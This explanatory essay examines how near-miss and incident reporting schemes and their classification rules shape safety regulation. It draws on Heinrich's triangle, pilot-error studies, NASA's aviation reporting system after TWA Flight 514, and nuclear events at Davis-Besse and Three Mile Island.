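# Near-miss reporting and incident taxonomies: how the classification of incidents shapes safety rules

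## How a classified event becomes a safety rule

Near-miss reporting means collecting accounts of events that could have hurt someone but did not, so that people can deal with the cause before someone is hurt. Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical works and hospitals have done this for decades, usually alongside reports of real accidents, and companies that build driverless cars and AI systems now have to report some events too. A large system receives more reports than anyone can read. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a total of 106,087 for American aviation in 2023. The people who run such systems therefore sort the reports into an incident taxonomy, a set of categories with definitions and rules for applying them, and regulators mostly work from the sorted version.

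Much of the case for studying near misses is that accidents are too rare to learn from. *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (US National Academies, 2009) observed that fatal crashes on big passenger airlines are so rare that their rate may not show soon enough whether new equipment has helped. Near misses are much more common. *Patient Safety* (US Institute of Medicine, 2004) put them at 7 to 100 times as common as events that harm a patient.

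The argument also assumes that near misses and accidents have the same causes, which is less certain than it sounds. The Institute of Medicine cites railway research that found broadly similar patterns of failure in both, but its hospital evidence is more mixed. Lack of knowledge about a drug contributed to both harmless and harmful medication errors, yet modest overdoses were more likely to cause harm than massive ones because staff were more likely to give them. Near-miss reports may well overrepresent errors that are easy to spot.

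### Hazard, near miss, accident, incident

A loose carpet on an office staircase is a hazard, a condition that could cause harm, even if no one has tripped on it yet. If a clerk trips on it but grabs the handrail and stays upright, that is a near miss. If the clerk falls and breaks a wrist, it is an accident. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a guide for employers from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses these terms in a similar way.

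The term "incident" has no single definition. In the HSE guide it covers near misses and "undesired circumstances", so it includes a loose carpet but not a broken wrist. *Introduction to Incident Investigation*, a course book from the British examination board NEBOSH, uses it for any occurrence at work that could or does cause harm, which includes the broken wrist but excludes a carpet that nobody has tripped on. In practice an incident is any event that people must or may report under a given scheme, so a count of incidents means little unless the reader knows which scheme produced it.

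Other terms also vary in meaning. British aviation regulations of 1996, quoted in Johnson's *Detection and Notification* (2003), classify serious structural damage to an aircraft as an accident even if no one on board is seriously hurt. They reserve "serious incident" for circumstances in which an accident nearly occurred.

### Noticing and reporting

Before the clerk's stumble can lead to a rule about staircases, someone has to notice and report it, a coder has to label it, an analyst has to count the labels, a regulator has to rank the results, and officials have to draft the rule. The Institute of Medicine describes a seven-step version of this process, based on work by the safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf and colleagues. One step is selecting which reports to pursue, because a working system soon receives more near misses than its staff can investigate. The last step is checking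 whether the remedy worked.

Many events are never reported. A clerk who grabs the rail may not notice that anything happened, and according to the Institute of Medicine, hospital staff sometimes prevent harm without realizing it. Some people keep quiet because somebody got hurt. HSE's guide gives the example of a worker who turns the wrong valve and releases boiling water. The worker will probably explain that the valves all look the same if the water hits no one, but may say they don't know how it happened if it scalds a colleague.

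In a study Johnson recounts, Jha and colleagues used three methods to search nine hospital units over eight months for adverse drug events (injuries from medicines). Of the 617 events that at least one method found, reviewers reading patients' charts caught 65%, a computer monitor 45%, and voluntary reports only 4%.

An event must also meet a reporting threshold to enter the records. British employers must report an injury if it keeps an employee off work for more than seven days or appears on a list of specified injuries. HSE estimates that 680,000 workers were injured in 2024/25, based on self-reports in a national survey. Employers reported 59,219 injuries, or roughly one for every eleven. Most of the gap comes from the threshold, since 556,000 of the injuries in the survey led to seven days' absence or less. Some of it comes from non-compliance, as HSE estimates that employers report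 only about half of the injuries they should. The employers' figures therefore leave out a clerk who sprains an ankle and returns to work a few days later, as well as anyone who trips but avoids injury by catching the handrail.

### Coding

When a clerk breaks a wrist falling on a staircase, a coder has to label the accident as a trip on the level or a fall from a height. Either label is defensible until someone writes a coding rule. The choice determines whether the injury is counted in the most common category or the one that causes the most deaths. Slips, trips and falls on the same level made up 30% of the injuries that British employers reported in 2024/25, while falls from a height made up only 8%. But falls from a height were the leading cause of fatal injury at work in 2025/26, according to Gordons' *HSE publishes annual report on work-related fatal injury statistics* (2026).

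A classification scheme also leaves some events out entirely. According to *Work related fatal injuries 2026* (2026), HSE's total of 126 workers killed in 2025/26 excludes fatal diseases and fatal accidents on any transport system except the railways. It therefore omits a sales representative who dies in a motorway crash between clients, as well as the 2,146 people who died in 2024 of mesothelioma, a cancer, after past exposure to asbestos. HSE publishes the mesothelioma figure a few lines away from the accident total. That figure is about seventeen times the accident total, so anyone who reads the accident total as all deaths caused by work misses far more deaths than it includes.

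Events that fit no other category go into a residual one, usually called "other". NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation staff, and its analysts send warnings to whoever can fix a problem. From 2014 to 2023, "Other" was the third-largest subject of those warnings, with 214 out of 1,556. An analyst cannot tell from the total alone whether the category holds 214 unrelated problems or a new hazard that keeps recurring. To find out, someone has to read the narratives, the free-text accounts that reporters wrote, not all of which survive. Fewer than a fifth of the reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, and NASA destroys the originals to protect the people who sent them.

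A well-drawn boundary is still no use if coders apply it differently. The usual check is to have two people code the same reports separately and calculate Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p is the share of reports on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Suppose two coders classify 100 falls, and each labels 20 as falls from a height and 80 as same-level falls. They agree on 10 falls from a height and 70 same-level falls, so p = 0.80. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the falls, which is pₑ. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, well below the raw agreement of 0.80.

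The numbers come from Bland's artificial example in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook. Bland adds another observer who never uses the rarer label. That observer also agrees with the first 80% of the time, but kappa is zero.

Researchers disagree about how high kappa should be. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called "moderate", but McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, considers anything below 0.60 inadequate. McHugh also points out that finer distinctions are harder to code consistently, so a more detailed taxonomy may reduce agreement. Bland warns that when one category is rare, kappa will almost always be low unless the coders agree perfectly. This is a problem in safety work, because the rare category is often the one that involves deaths.

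### Counting

Counting the incidents under each label gives an analyst a numerator, but a rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of flights, hours, patients or trips up the stairs. Twenty stumbles a year would be alarming on a staircase that ten people use but unremarkable in a railway station. When reporting is voluntary, the numerator is unreliable too, because the number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people choose to report, and the analyst knows neither. If reports about the stairs double after a safety campaign, the carpet may have got worse, or staff may have become more willing to report.

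Figures in Johnson's *Motivations for Incident Reporting* (2003) show that the number of reports can be a misleading measure of risk. In 1997 American airline crews sent NASA 22,908 reports, and pilots in general aviation (largely private flying) sent 8,384. Airline crews filed roughly four times as many reports per hour flown, but general aviation had 7.19 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 0.31 for the large airlines. Johnson's explanation is that airline pilots would lose their livelihood if they lost their licence, and a report to NASA brings some protection from penalties. They may also suspect that a colleague or a controller will report the event anyway.

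For reasons like these, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, generally advises against using the reports to work out distributions or trends, but calls them potentially very effective for identifying hazards. A single good report is enough to prompt an investigation, which is needed because NASA does not verify the reports it receives, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. But even a thousand reports of a hazard are not enough to work out how likely it is to cause an accident. To estimate rates, NASA developed a separate survey, which the National Academies reviewed, that asked pilots how many hours and flight legs they had flown as well as what had gone wrong.

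### Ranking, and writing the rule

A regulator with a limited budget has to rank hazards, and the ranking depends on what the classification scheme sorts by. The simplest schemes sort by the harm done. HSE's 2004 guide has a severity scale that runs from fatal through major, serious and minor injury to damage only, so the clerk's stumble has no place on it. The Institute of Medicine lists "consequence driven" among the standing faults of reporting systems, meaning that investigators give an event attention in proportion to how badly it turned out.

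A scheme can instead sort incidents by cause. HSE distinguishes immediate, underlying and root causes. In the staircase example, these might be the carpet, a missed inspection, and the firm's failure to assign inspections to anyone. The resulting rule could be about carpets, inspections or management duties, depending on how far back the coder traces the cause.

The events a reporting scheme accepts also affect which causes look most common. Johnson describes a study by Wright of 165 confidential reports from Scottish railway staff. Technical faults made up 20.7% of the causes of near misses, such as a train sliding past its platform, but only 1.3% of the causes of unsafe acts, such as a driver testing the brakes in a way that could not give a true result. Organisational and managerial failings made up 54.3% of the causes of unsafe acts. A regulator who collected only the near misses would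 have had much more reason to spend money on equipment.

A scheme can also sort events by potential severity, the harm they could credibly have done. A fall downstairs that causes no injury, for example, could have broken someone's neck. HSE tells employers to decide how deeply to investigate based on the potential consequences and the chance of a repeat, not simply on the injury that resulted, because the outcome often depends on luck.

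An invented factory shows how much turns on the choice. Its staff file 1,000 reports in a year, and the scheme has three categories.

| Category | Reports | Injuries | Worst credible outcome of one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips on wet floors | 700 | 40 | Broken hip, occasionally fatal |
| Cuts at cutting machines | 250 | 110 | Lost fingers |
| Leaks of solvent vapour | 50 | 0 | Explosion that kills 20 |

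If incidents are ranked by number of reports, slips come first, which points to a rule about drainage and flooring. Ranking by injuries puts the cutting machines first and points to a rule about guards. The leaks have hurt nobody, but they come first when incidents are ranked by potential severity, and the natural rule would then require vapour detectors and automatic shut-off valves.

Small changes to the classification scheme also change the result. If slips are split by location, into 240 in the loading bay, 235 in the corridors and 225 in the canteen, cutting machines become the largest category, with 250 events, although the events themselves are the same. If the scheme includes only events that injured someone, the leaks disappear from the records.

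Basing safety rules on potential severity requires a guess about how often an incident would be fatal, which the reports cannot supply. Suppose one leak in 500 would ignite and kill 20 people. Fifty leaks a year then carry an expected toll of 50 × 20 / 500 = 2 deaths. If the true figure is one in 50,000, the expected toll is 0.02, which is lower than the 0.07 expected from 700 slips a year if just one slip in 10,000 is fatal. Fifty leaks without a fire would be likely at either rate.

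A ranking does not become a rule by itself, either. NASA has no direct authority to correct the problems its reporters describe and can only pass them on. Regulators weigh cost, law and public alarm, and a bad enough disaster can produce a rule without anyone consulting a taxonomy. A scheme's influence therefore has to be established case by case, by asking whether another reasonable threshold or boundary would have put a different hazard at the top. If not, the danger itself is probably enough to explain the rule. The other cases make the history of these schemes worth studying, because they can show when the scheme, and not the underlying danger, determines what regulators act on.

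## 1931–1976: Minor events as warnings, and the first confidential reports from pilots

Much of the case for recording minor mishaps goes back to *Industrial Accident Prevention*, which H. W. Heinrich published in 1931 after 17 years in American industry, mainly in insurance. He estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. He counted a slip or a falling object as an accident even if it hurt no one, so the 300 are roughly what people now call near misses. Safety trainers still draw the three numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

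### Heinrich's triangle

In *Reviewing Heinrich*, the safety consultant Manuele (2011) points out that Heinrich called an injury major if the case went to an insurer or the state compensation commissioner, and minor if it was a scratch or bruise that needed first aid. People often mistake the major injury at the top for a death. Manuele describes a safety director whose firm had one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year, and who thought this confirmed the ratio of 1 to 29, although all 31 were major injuries by Heinrich's definition.

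Nobody can check where the numbers came from. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of the book, told Manuele that he and his co-authors had only the earlier editions to work from. The first three editions mention an "absorbing study" without giving its size, and the fourth, in 1959, puts it at over 5,000 cases. Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents without reporting new data. In 1931 they all had the same cause, in 1941 they were "of the same kind", and by 1950 they also involved the same person. Manuele calculates that 5,000 cases in these proportions would have included more than 4,500 without an injury. Hardly anyone kept files on such events at the time, and Manuele doubts that the data existed. Heinrich called the figures an estimate, and they are probably best read as a rough guess.

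The triangle also combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that the ratio is fixed, so a firm that halves its minor accidents will also halve its major ones. The other is that minor and major accidents have the same causes, which researchers call the common cause hypothesis. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, argues that neither claim follows from the other. Railway track workers, for example, tend to have either a near miss or a fatal accident, because people hit by trains rarely escape with minor injuries. Their ratio differs greatly from Heinrich's, yet the same missing lookout could explain both the near misses and the deaths. Conversely, a factory could have 300 paper cuts for every boiler explosion for decades and still learn nothing from the paper cuts about preventing explosions, because the two have different causes.

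### Does the ratio hold?

Later counts produced very different ratios. Wright describes Frank Bird's study of 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies, which found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 harmless incidents for each serious injury. West German records suggested 70,000 near-accidents for each death. These figures cover different kinds of work and define the most serious outcome differently, so they don't contradict each other, but a manager has no reason to expect any particular ratio at a given site.

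American insurance claims suggest that serious accidents decline more slowly than minor ones, which matters for prevention. In figures that Manuele cites, claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell only about a third as much as claims under $2,000 between 1999 and 2003, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much.

EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* describes a similar pattern in the national figures. Recorded injuries fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, but 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. This evidence is limited because it compares an injury rate with a count of deaths, which can rise simply because more people are working.

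Other evidence suggests that minor and serious accidents are loosely connected. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book reported that over 40 years the accident rate had fallen by 80%, and the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities by 67%. The book treated this as only a partial success for the policy of targeting minor accidents. Wright thinks it looks more like evidence that the two kinds of accident are related. That seems right, although a general improvement in working conditions could have reduced both.

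In the largest test, which used records from more than 25,000 mining establishments, Yorio and Moore (2018) examined whether injuries at a site made a later death there more likely, and whether the effect weakened as the injuries became milder. Their paper, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, found that the effect weakened steadily when they graded injuries by working days lost, as the triangle implies. According to ISHN's *The safety triangle*, an interview about the study, this pattern disappeared when they graded the same injuries by the US mine safety regulator's severity categories. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found, with some caveats, that less serious incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a later year.

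The link between minor and severe accidents is loose partly because many minor accidents could never have killed anyone. The Campbell Institute, an American workplace safety body, objects that the classic triangle treats every near miss and minor injury as a potential disaster, which draws attention away from the ones that are. Manuele suggests that frequent accidents may warn of severe ones if they involve a high-energy source, such as powered vehicles or live electrical equipment. In practice, this means sorting accidents by how severe they could have been.

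### Do near misses and accidents share causes?

Heinrich's evidence for shared causes was a chart based on 50,000 accidents. Faulty instruction, inattention and other causes appeared in similar proportions whether the result was a major injury, a minor one or none. Wright points out that Heinrich gave each accident a single cause, apparently did all the coding alone, and never tested whether another coder would agree. The chart is missing from later editions of his book.

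By 1980 the book had reversed its position. Petersen and his co-authors pointed out that handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities, while electricity accounted for 13% of the latter and a negligible share of lesser injuries. Wright replies that they were confusing the frequency and severity of accidents with their causes. Electricity describes a type of accident, and Heinrich had insisted in 1931 that accident types were not causes. The same cause, such as a firm's failure to train its staff, may strain one worker's back and electrocute another.

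Wright's point is valid, but so is the one in the 1980 edition. An official choosing between a rule about lifting and one about wiring needs to know which kills people, and can't learn that from the hypothesis.

Wright then tested the hypothesis on 240 incidents from one British railway company, divided into those that caused death or injury, those that caused only damage, and near misses. The incidents came from formal inquiries, investigations of trains that had passed a red signal, and confidential reports from staff. Coders could assign several of 21 causal factors to one incident, and they assigned 750 codes in all. Only three factors differed significantly between the groups: training, procedures, and "knowledge-based" errors, which people make when they have to reason through an unfamiliar problem.

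Wright calls this qualified support for the hypothesis. The 750 codes were spread over 21 factors, so each factor came up only about 36 times on average across all three groups, and the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Wright also lists as a limitation that the original investigations differed in depth and purpose. An investigator who spends months on a fatal crash will probably find causes that a driver's confidential report leaves out.

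*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), a later study of Dutch trains passing red signals, found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. The events were comparable because each began with a train passing a red signal.

The fixed ratio fails these tests, at least as a number that managers can use to predict deaths. The claim about shared causes holds in a narrower form. Studying near misses can probably reveal the causes of accidents of the same kind, and the best evidence for this comes from railways. Nothing here suggests that counting minor injuries from trips will tell managers much about explosions.

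### Taking "pilot error" apart

Heinrich's other famous statistic shows how a rule for classifying causes can produce a finding. He blamed 88% of industrial accidents on unsafe acts by people and 10% on unsafe machinery or physical conditions, and classed the remaining 2% as unpreventable. The figures came from 12,000 insurance claims and 63,000 records kept by plant owners. By his own account, his method did not allow an accident to have both a personal and a mechanical cause.

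Pennsylvania, unlike Heinrich, let coders record both an unsafe act and a hazardous physical condition as causes of the same injury, and they nearly always did. Of 91,773 injuries reported there in 1953, according to a safety manual that Manuele quotes, unsafe acts contributed to 93% of the non-fatal cases and hazardous physical conditions to 92%. These figures would have led a reader to look at the machines as well as hire the extra supervisors that Heinrich's table suggested.

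"Pilot error" was a similar label. An air force could use it to decide whom to retrain, but it didn't help engineers work out what to redesign. After the Second World War, psychologists at Wright Field, the American military's aircraft research centre in Ohio, began to classify these errors by what had confused the pilot. According to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022), Paul Fitts and Richard Jones used interviews and written reports in 1947 to study 460 errors in operating aircraft controls. They concluded that much so-called pilot error came from a mismatch between how designers and others assumed pilots worked and how pilots actually worked.

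Fitts and Jones's companion study of 270 errors in reading instruments, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Aero Medical Laboratory, 1947), shows how they collected and classified reports. They asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or watched someone else make. They kept the accounts anonymous, rejected any that lacked detail or came second-hand, and sorted the rest by the kind of confusion involved.

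| Type of error | Share of 270 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several pointers or dials wrongly | 18% | Misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet |
| Reversing an indication | 17% | Seeing a bank to the left as one to the right |
| Misunderstanding a signal | 14% | Taking "raise flaps" for "retract landing gear" |
| Failing to read a dial clearly | 14% | Poor lighting or worn markings |
| Mistaking one instrument for another | 13% | Reading engine pressure as engine speed |
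| Trusting an instrument that had failed | 9% | Following a dead flight indicator |
| Misreading scales, illusions, or forgetting to check | 15% | Reading "8" on a compass as 8 degrees, not 80 |

Misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet accounted for 13% of the accounts, more than any other single error. Fitts and Jones found that instrument errors were not confined to pilots of any one class or level of experience, so they were hard to blame on poor selection or lack of practice. They thought better instruments could eliminate most of the errors, but only after much more research. Each category suggested a question for that research, such as how to display altitude without several pointers, or whether all instruments should move in the same direction.

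The percentages depend on what pilots remembered, and a pilot is more likely to remember misreading an altimeter by 1,000 feet than a smaller slip. Fitts and Jones could also fit every account into a category because they had based the categories on those accounts. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the scheme to newer errors in flying, driving and using computers, and found that the categories for controls carried over better than those for instruments.

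The most often cited case is confusion between cockpit controls. If the flap and landing gear levers feel the same, a pilot who reaches for the flaps after landing can easily pull the landing gear lever instead and drop the aircraft on its belly. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis worked on controls that pilots could tell apart by touch, and The Mobility Forum notes that conventional aircraft still have them. American rules for large airliners (14 CFR 25.781) now prescribe the general shapes of the main cockpit knobs, including a wheel shape for the landing gear and a flap shape for the flaps.

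The link between the 460 errors and that rule is an inference. Chapanis's work on shaping the knobs came before Fitts arrived at Wright Field in July 1945, so the idea did not come from the 1947 classification. The classification probably helped by giving engineers and officials a count of errors that retraining alone was unlikely to prevent.

### Flight 514

Fitts and Jones had to ask pilots about their errors. Nearly thirty years later, American aviation still had no national system for collecting reports of such errors, and a crash in Virginia exposed the gap. This account follows *CFIT, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, N54328, Berryville, Virginia*, the report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the US.

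On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted from Washington National Airport to Dulles because of strong crosswinds. A controller cleared the crew for an approach when they were 44 nautical miles away, without giving a minimum altitude. The captain said "Eighteen hundred is the bottom", and the first officer started down to 1,800 feet. That altitude was safe only after a point called Round Hill, much closer to Dulles. The captain later noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart for a route leading to Round Hill, but decided that the clearance allowed them to go lower. The aircraft hit Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

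The crew and the controller understood "cleared for the approach" differently. The pilots thought a controller watching them on radar would not clear them until they could safely descend. The controller thought Flight 514 was not a "radar arrival" under the FAA's procedures, so the pilots were responsible for staying clear of the ground. FAA witnesses agreed that if the controller had classed it as a radar arrival, the crew would have received an altitude limit until Round Hill. The procedures did not define the term. The NTSB concluded that the procedures allowed the controller's classification, but that the flight should have counted as a radar arrival.

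In October, about six weeks before the crash, another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. They descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, landed safely, and realized their mistake only when they reviewed the approach afterwards. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) names their airline as United. The crew reported the event to United's internal scheme, started that January, which promised pilots anonymity and no punishment.

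According to the NTSB, United did contact the FAA's tower at Dulles, although people often say that the warning never left the company. The airline's representative came away believing that controllers would issue the clearance closer to the airport and monitor flights on radar when they could. United also showed the chart to several of its other pilots, who all read it correctly. It then decided that it didn't need to make a recommendation to the FAA, and sent its crews a notice that began by reminding them that the words "cleared for approach" generally put them "on their own". NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says instead that United told its pilots but that no system existed to tell everyone else.

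The US Air Force and TWA had also warned the FAA that pilots might take the phrase as permission to descend without restriction, and the NTSB criticised the agency for failing to respond to concerns that went back several years. A national reporting system would have spread United's warning to other airlines. It is less certain that the FAA would have acted, because it had already been told about the problem and had not done so.

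The crash, which killed 92 people, quickly led to changes. Flight Safety Foundation's *'Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding'* lists a requirement for airliners to carry a device that warns crews when they are too close to the ground, and new procedures that made controllers give altitude limits on approaches of this kind. The October near miss could have justified such a rule before the crash.

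### How NASA's reporting system works

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In May 1975 the FAA announced a reporting programme with some protection from penalties, but pilots would be reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. That August the FAA agreed to hand the work to NASA, which had a strong reputation in aviation and no power to punish anyone. The FAA would pay for the system and grant immunity, and NASA would set its policy and run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

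*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) describes how the system handled reports in its first three months. Pilots, controllers and others filled in a form with a strip for their name and contact details. NASA staff first checked whether the report concerned a crime or an accident. If it did, they left the name attached and passed reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA. Twelve of the first 1,464 reports concerned accidents. NASA's lawyers considered whether one report described a possible crime and decided that it did not.

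An analyst then read each remaining report and contacted the reporter if something was missing. Being able to follow up is the advantage of a confidential system over an anonymous one, and about 99% of reporters gave enough detail for NASA to reach them. The staff then removed the identifying details and sent the strip back to the reporter, who could keep it as proof of filing. NASA kept no record of the name. For 46 days after the event, it kept a separate file with the date, time, place and type of occurrence, so that the FAA could check whether a report existed before it penalised someone. The FAA asked 169 times in the first quarter and found a report in only 16 cases, which suggests that few of the people it was pursuing had used the system to protect themselves from penalties.

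Under the current terms, set out in FAA circular 00-46F, a pilot who files a report can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but the FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule. This immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had no other violation in the past five years. A separate regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, stops the FAA from using the report itself as evidence, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

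Analysts next summarised the report and coded it by details such as the phase of flight and the type of operation. Billings and colleagues found that 27% of the early reports concerned approach and landing, more than any other phase. About a quarter of the reports applied to every type of operation, so that category gave little indication of where the problem lay. The designers thought the most valuable findings would come from studying large numbers of coded reports, but their computer system was not ready that spring, so every warning NASA sent out in the first quarter came from people reading the reports themselves.

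When a report described an urgent problem, NASA sent an alert bulletin to the FAA or another body that could act. It sent 130 in the first quarter, roughly one for every eleven reports. In February 2026, by NASA's figures, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246. Even allowing for alerts that draw on several reports, a reporter is now much less likely to prompt one, perhaps partly because the most obvious defects were fixed long ago. Since 2006 the public has also been able to search a database of selected reports with identifying details removed.

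### What the reports changed

One of the early bulletins described a danger much like the one that killed the people on Flight 514. A pilot flying by sight into Las Vegas on a moonless night had clearance to descend to 3,500 feet, and then followed a controller's instruction to turn. The pilot saw obstruction lights ahead and asked three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report from Las Vegas. Without waiting for a fatal accident, the FAA's regional office barred the tower from assigning aircraft flying by sight an altitude below the legal minimum, and began to consider a similar rule for the whole country.

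Another bulletin concerned a navigation point near Dallas called ABELS. A controller told a crew to descend to 5,000 feet "when ABELS", meaning after they passed it, but the pilot heard "when able" and started down at once. The FAA's local office began the paperwork to rename the point.

A third described pilots landing by mistake on taxiways that run parallel to runways. At Pontiac, Michigan, the response was to paint "taxiway only" on the surface. In Atlanta, FAA officials looked at the same problem and decided that their markings were good enough. Billings and colleagues count 70 of the 108 replies to the bulletins as cases where somebody was taking action, but in 19 of those the work had begun before the bulletin arrived. The report may have made the difference in the other 51, a little under half of all the replies.

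In an anniversary newsletter, NASA says that ASRS also had considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical parts of a flight, and that it helped change the title "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring". It is hard to tell how much of either change would have happened anyway. The Las Vegas case is smaller, but it is better evidence of ASRS's influence because the bulletin and the FAA's reply are both on record.

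NASA concedes that no one can know how many accidents its reporting system has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the system cannot show how often a hazard occurs. It also cannot force anyone to act on reports, including those about helicopters near Washington before the 2025 collision there. Even so, healthcare, firefighting and other fields have built their own versions, and some people now want one for AI.

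Confidentiality makes reports harder to check, because the details an investigator needs are often the ones that would identify the person who sent the report. When NASA passed on a complaint about traffic warnings at Spokane, the FAA replied that the report lacked enough detail to trace what had happened, and asked for dates, times and altitudes. NASA answered that it usually left out dates and times to protect the people involved.

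Analysts also lose information when they turn a story into a problem that somebody can fix. One pilot, flying home at night with his family, could not switch on the runway lights by radio. Rather than divert to an airport 50 miles away and get home from there, he tried to find the runway with his landing lights and narrowly escaped a serious accident. The alert bulletin said only that the airport's lighting system was unreliable, and the Illinois aviation authority agreed to check the lights.

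## 1977–2002: Nuclear near misses ranked by the probability of core damage

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Eighteen months later, the same kind of failure helped destroy a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators had not heard about the Davis-Besse incident.

Both plants were pressurized-water reactors. In this design, water at high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply of water, called feedwater, removes it. A tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure, and a relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high. At Davis-Besse, a false signal cut the feedwater to one steam generator. The reactor water heated up, and the relief valve opened nine times and then stayed open. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes.

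As the pressure dropped, water in the reactor boiled and pushed up the level in the pressurizer. The operators took the high reading to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, so they turned off the emergency pumps that were replacing what leaked out. The shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, realized what was wrong after about twenty minutes, and the crew stopped the leak by closing a second valve. The reactor was running at only 9.5% power, and the core survived.

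Three Mile Island lost its feedwater on 28 March 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *IE Bulletin 79-05A*, issued eight days later, the relief valve opened as the pressure rose and then failed to close. The operators cut back the emergency pumps for the same reason as the crew at Davis-Besse, but this time the leak continued for more than two hours and about half the core melted.

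### Why the warning did not spread

Davis-Besse reported its event on 7 October 1977. An NRC record describes it as a false signal that caused a rise in pressure, with "valve" as the component and a missing relay as the cause. Another NRC account put the event under "Valve malfunctions" and listed three systems that had failed. These labels were accurate, but they did not show that a rising water level could mislead a crew into turning off its emergency pumps.

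The plant's own report did not call this an error either. Derivan recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the NRC's regional office objected to the omission. But the narrative's main author had been in the control room and believed that the crew had done what its training required.

Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, came closer to recognizing the danger. On 1 November 1977 Kelly, an engineer at the company, wrote a memo suggesting guidelines for operators on using the pumps. His colleague Walters replied nine days later that the Davis-Besse crew had responded correctly, given its training. Walters also assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a leak. At Davis-Besse they had moved in opposite directions, which Kelly's memo did not point out.

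Derivan blames the manufacturer's training for the accident, which also defends Derivan's own crew, but the memos support the main point. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the 1977 event had foreshadowed parts of the accident. It criticized the companies for failing to share and act on safety information, and found a similar problem at the NRC. A better heading on the report of the 1977 event might have brought it more readers, but probably would not have been enough, because engineers who studied the event closely still missed its significance.

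### What plants must report

In May 1982 the NRC proposed to revise its system of licensee event reports and write it into federal regulations. The NRC said that most of the comments it received questioned what the reporting criteria meant or why it needed particular events and details. The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.73, took effect in 1984.

Plants now have 60 days to send a written report, and a companion rule, 10 CFR 50.72, requires immediate notice of more urgent events. The criteria in the NRC guidelines include a shutdown required by the plant's operating limits, operation in a condition that those limits prohibit, the discovery of a degraded or unanalyzed condition, and an event that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function". An event can qualify without injuring anyone or releasing radiation, so the reports include many near misses. Plants must file these reports,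 unlike pilots, who write to NASA voluntarily.

The NRC narrowed its reporting criteria in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000). Its staff had expected that dropping the requirement to report any condition outside the plant's design basis would reduce the number of reports and make the remaining ones more directly relevant to safety.

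The threshold still leaves a gap, because plants do not usually have to report the failure of a single part if the system has a spare. In October 2024 an emergency diesel generator failed a 24-hour test at Waterford, a plant in Louisiana. The plant issued no event report, but an inspection finding led the NRC to provisionally count the failure among the year's ten most risk-relevant events (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

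### How the NRC scores an event

The NRC identifies such events through its Accident Sequence Precursor program, which estimates how close each one came to damaging a reactor core. A committee reviewing the agency's methods had recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, before Three Mile Island, and the NRC started the program in 1979. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), reviewers first screen the event reports against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and reject about 85% of them. Analysts then use a computer model of the plant to calculate the risk from the rest.

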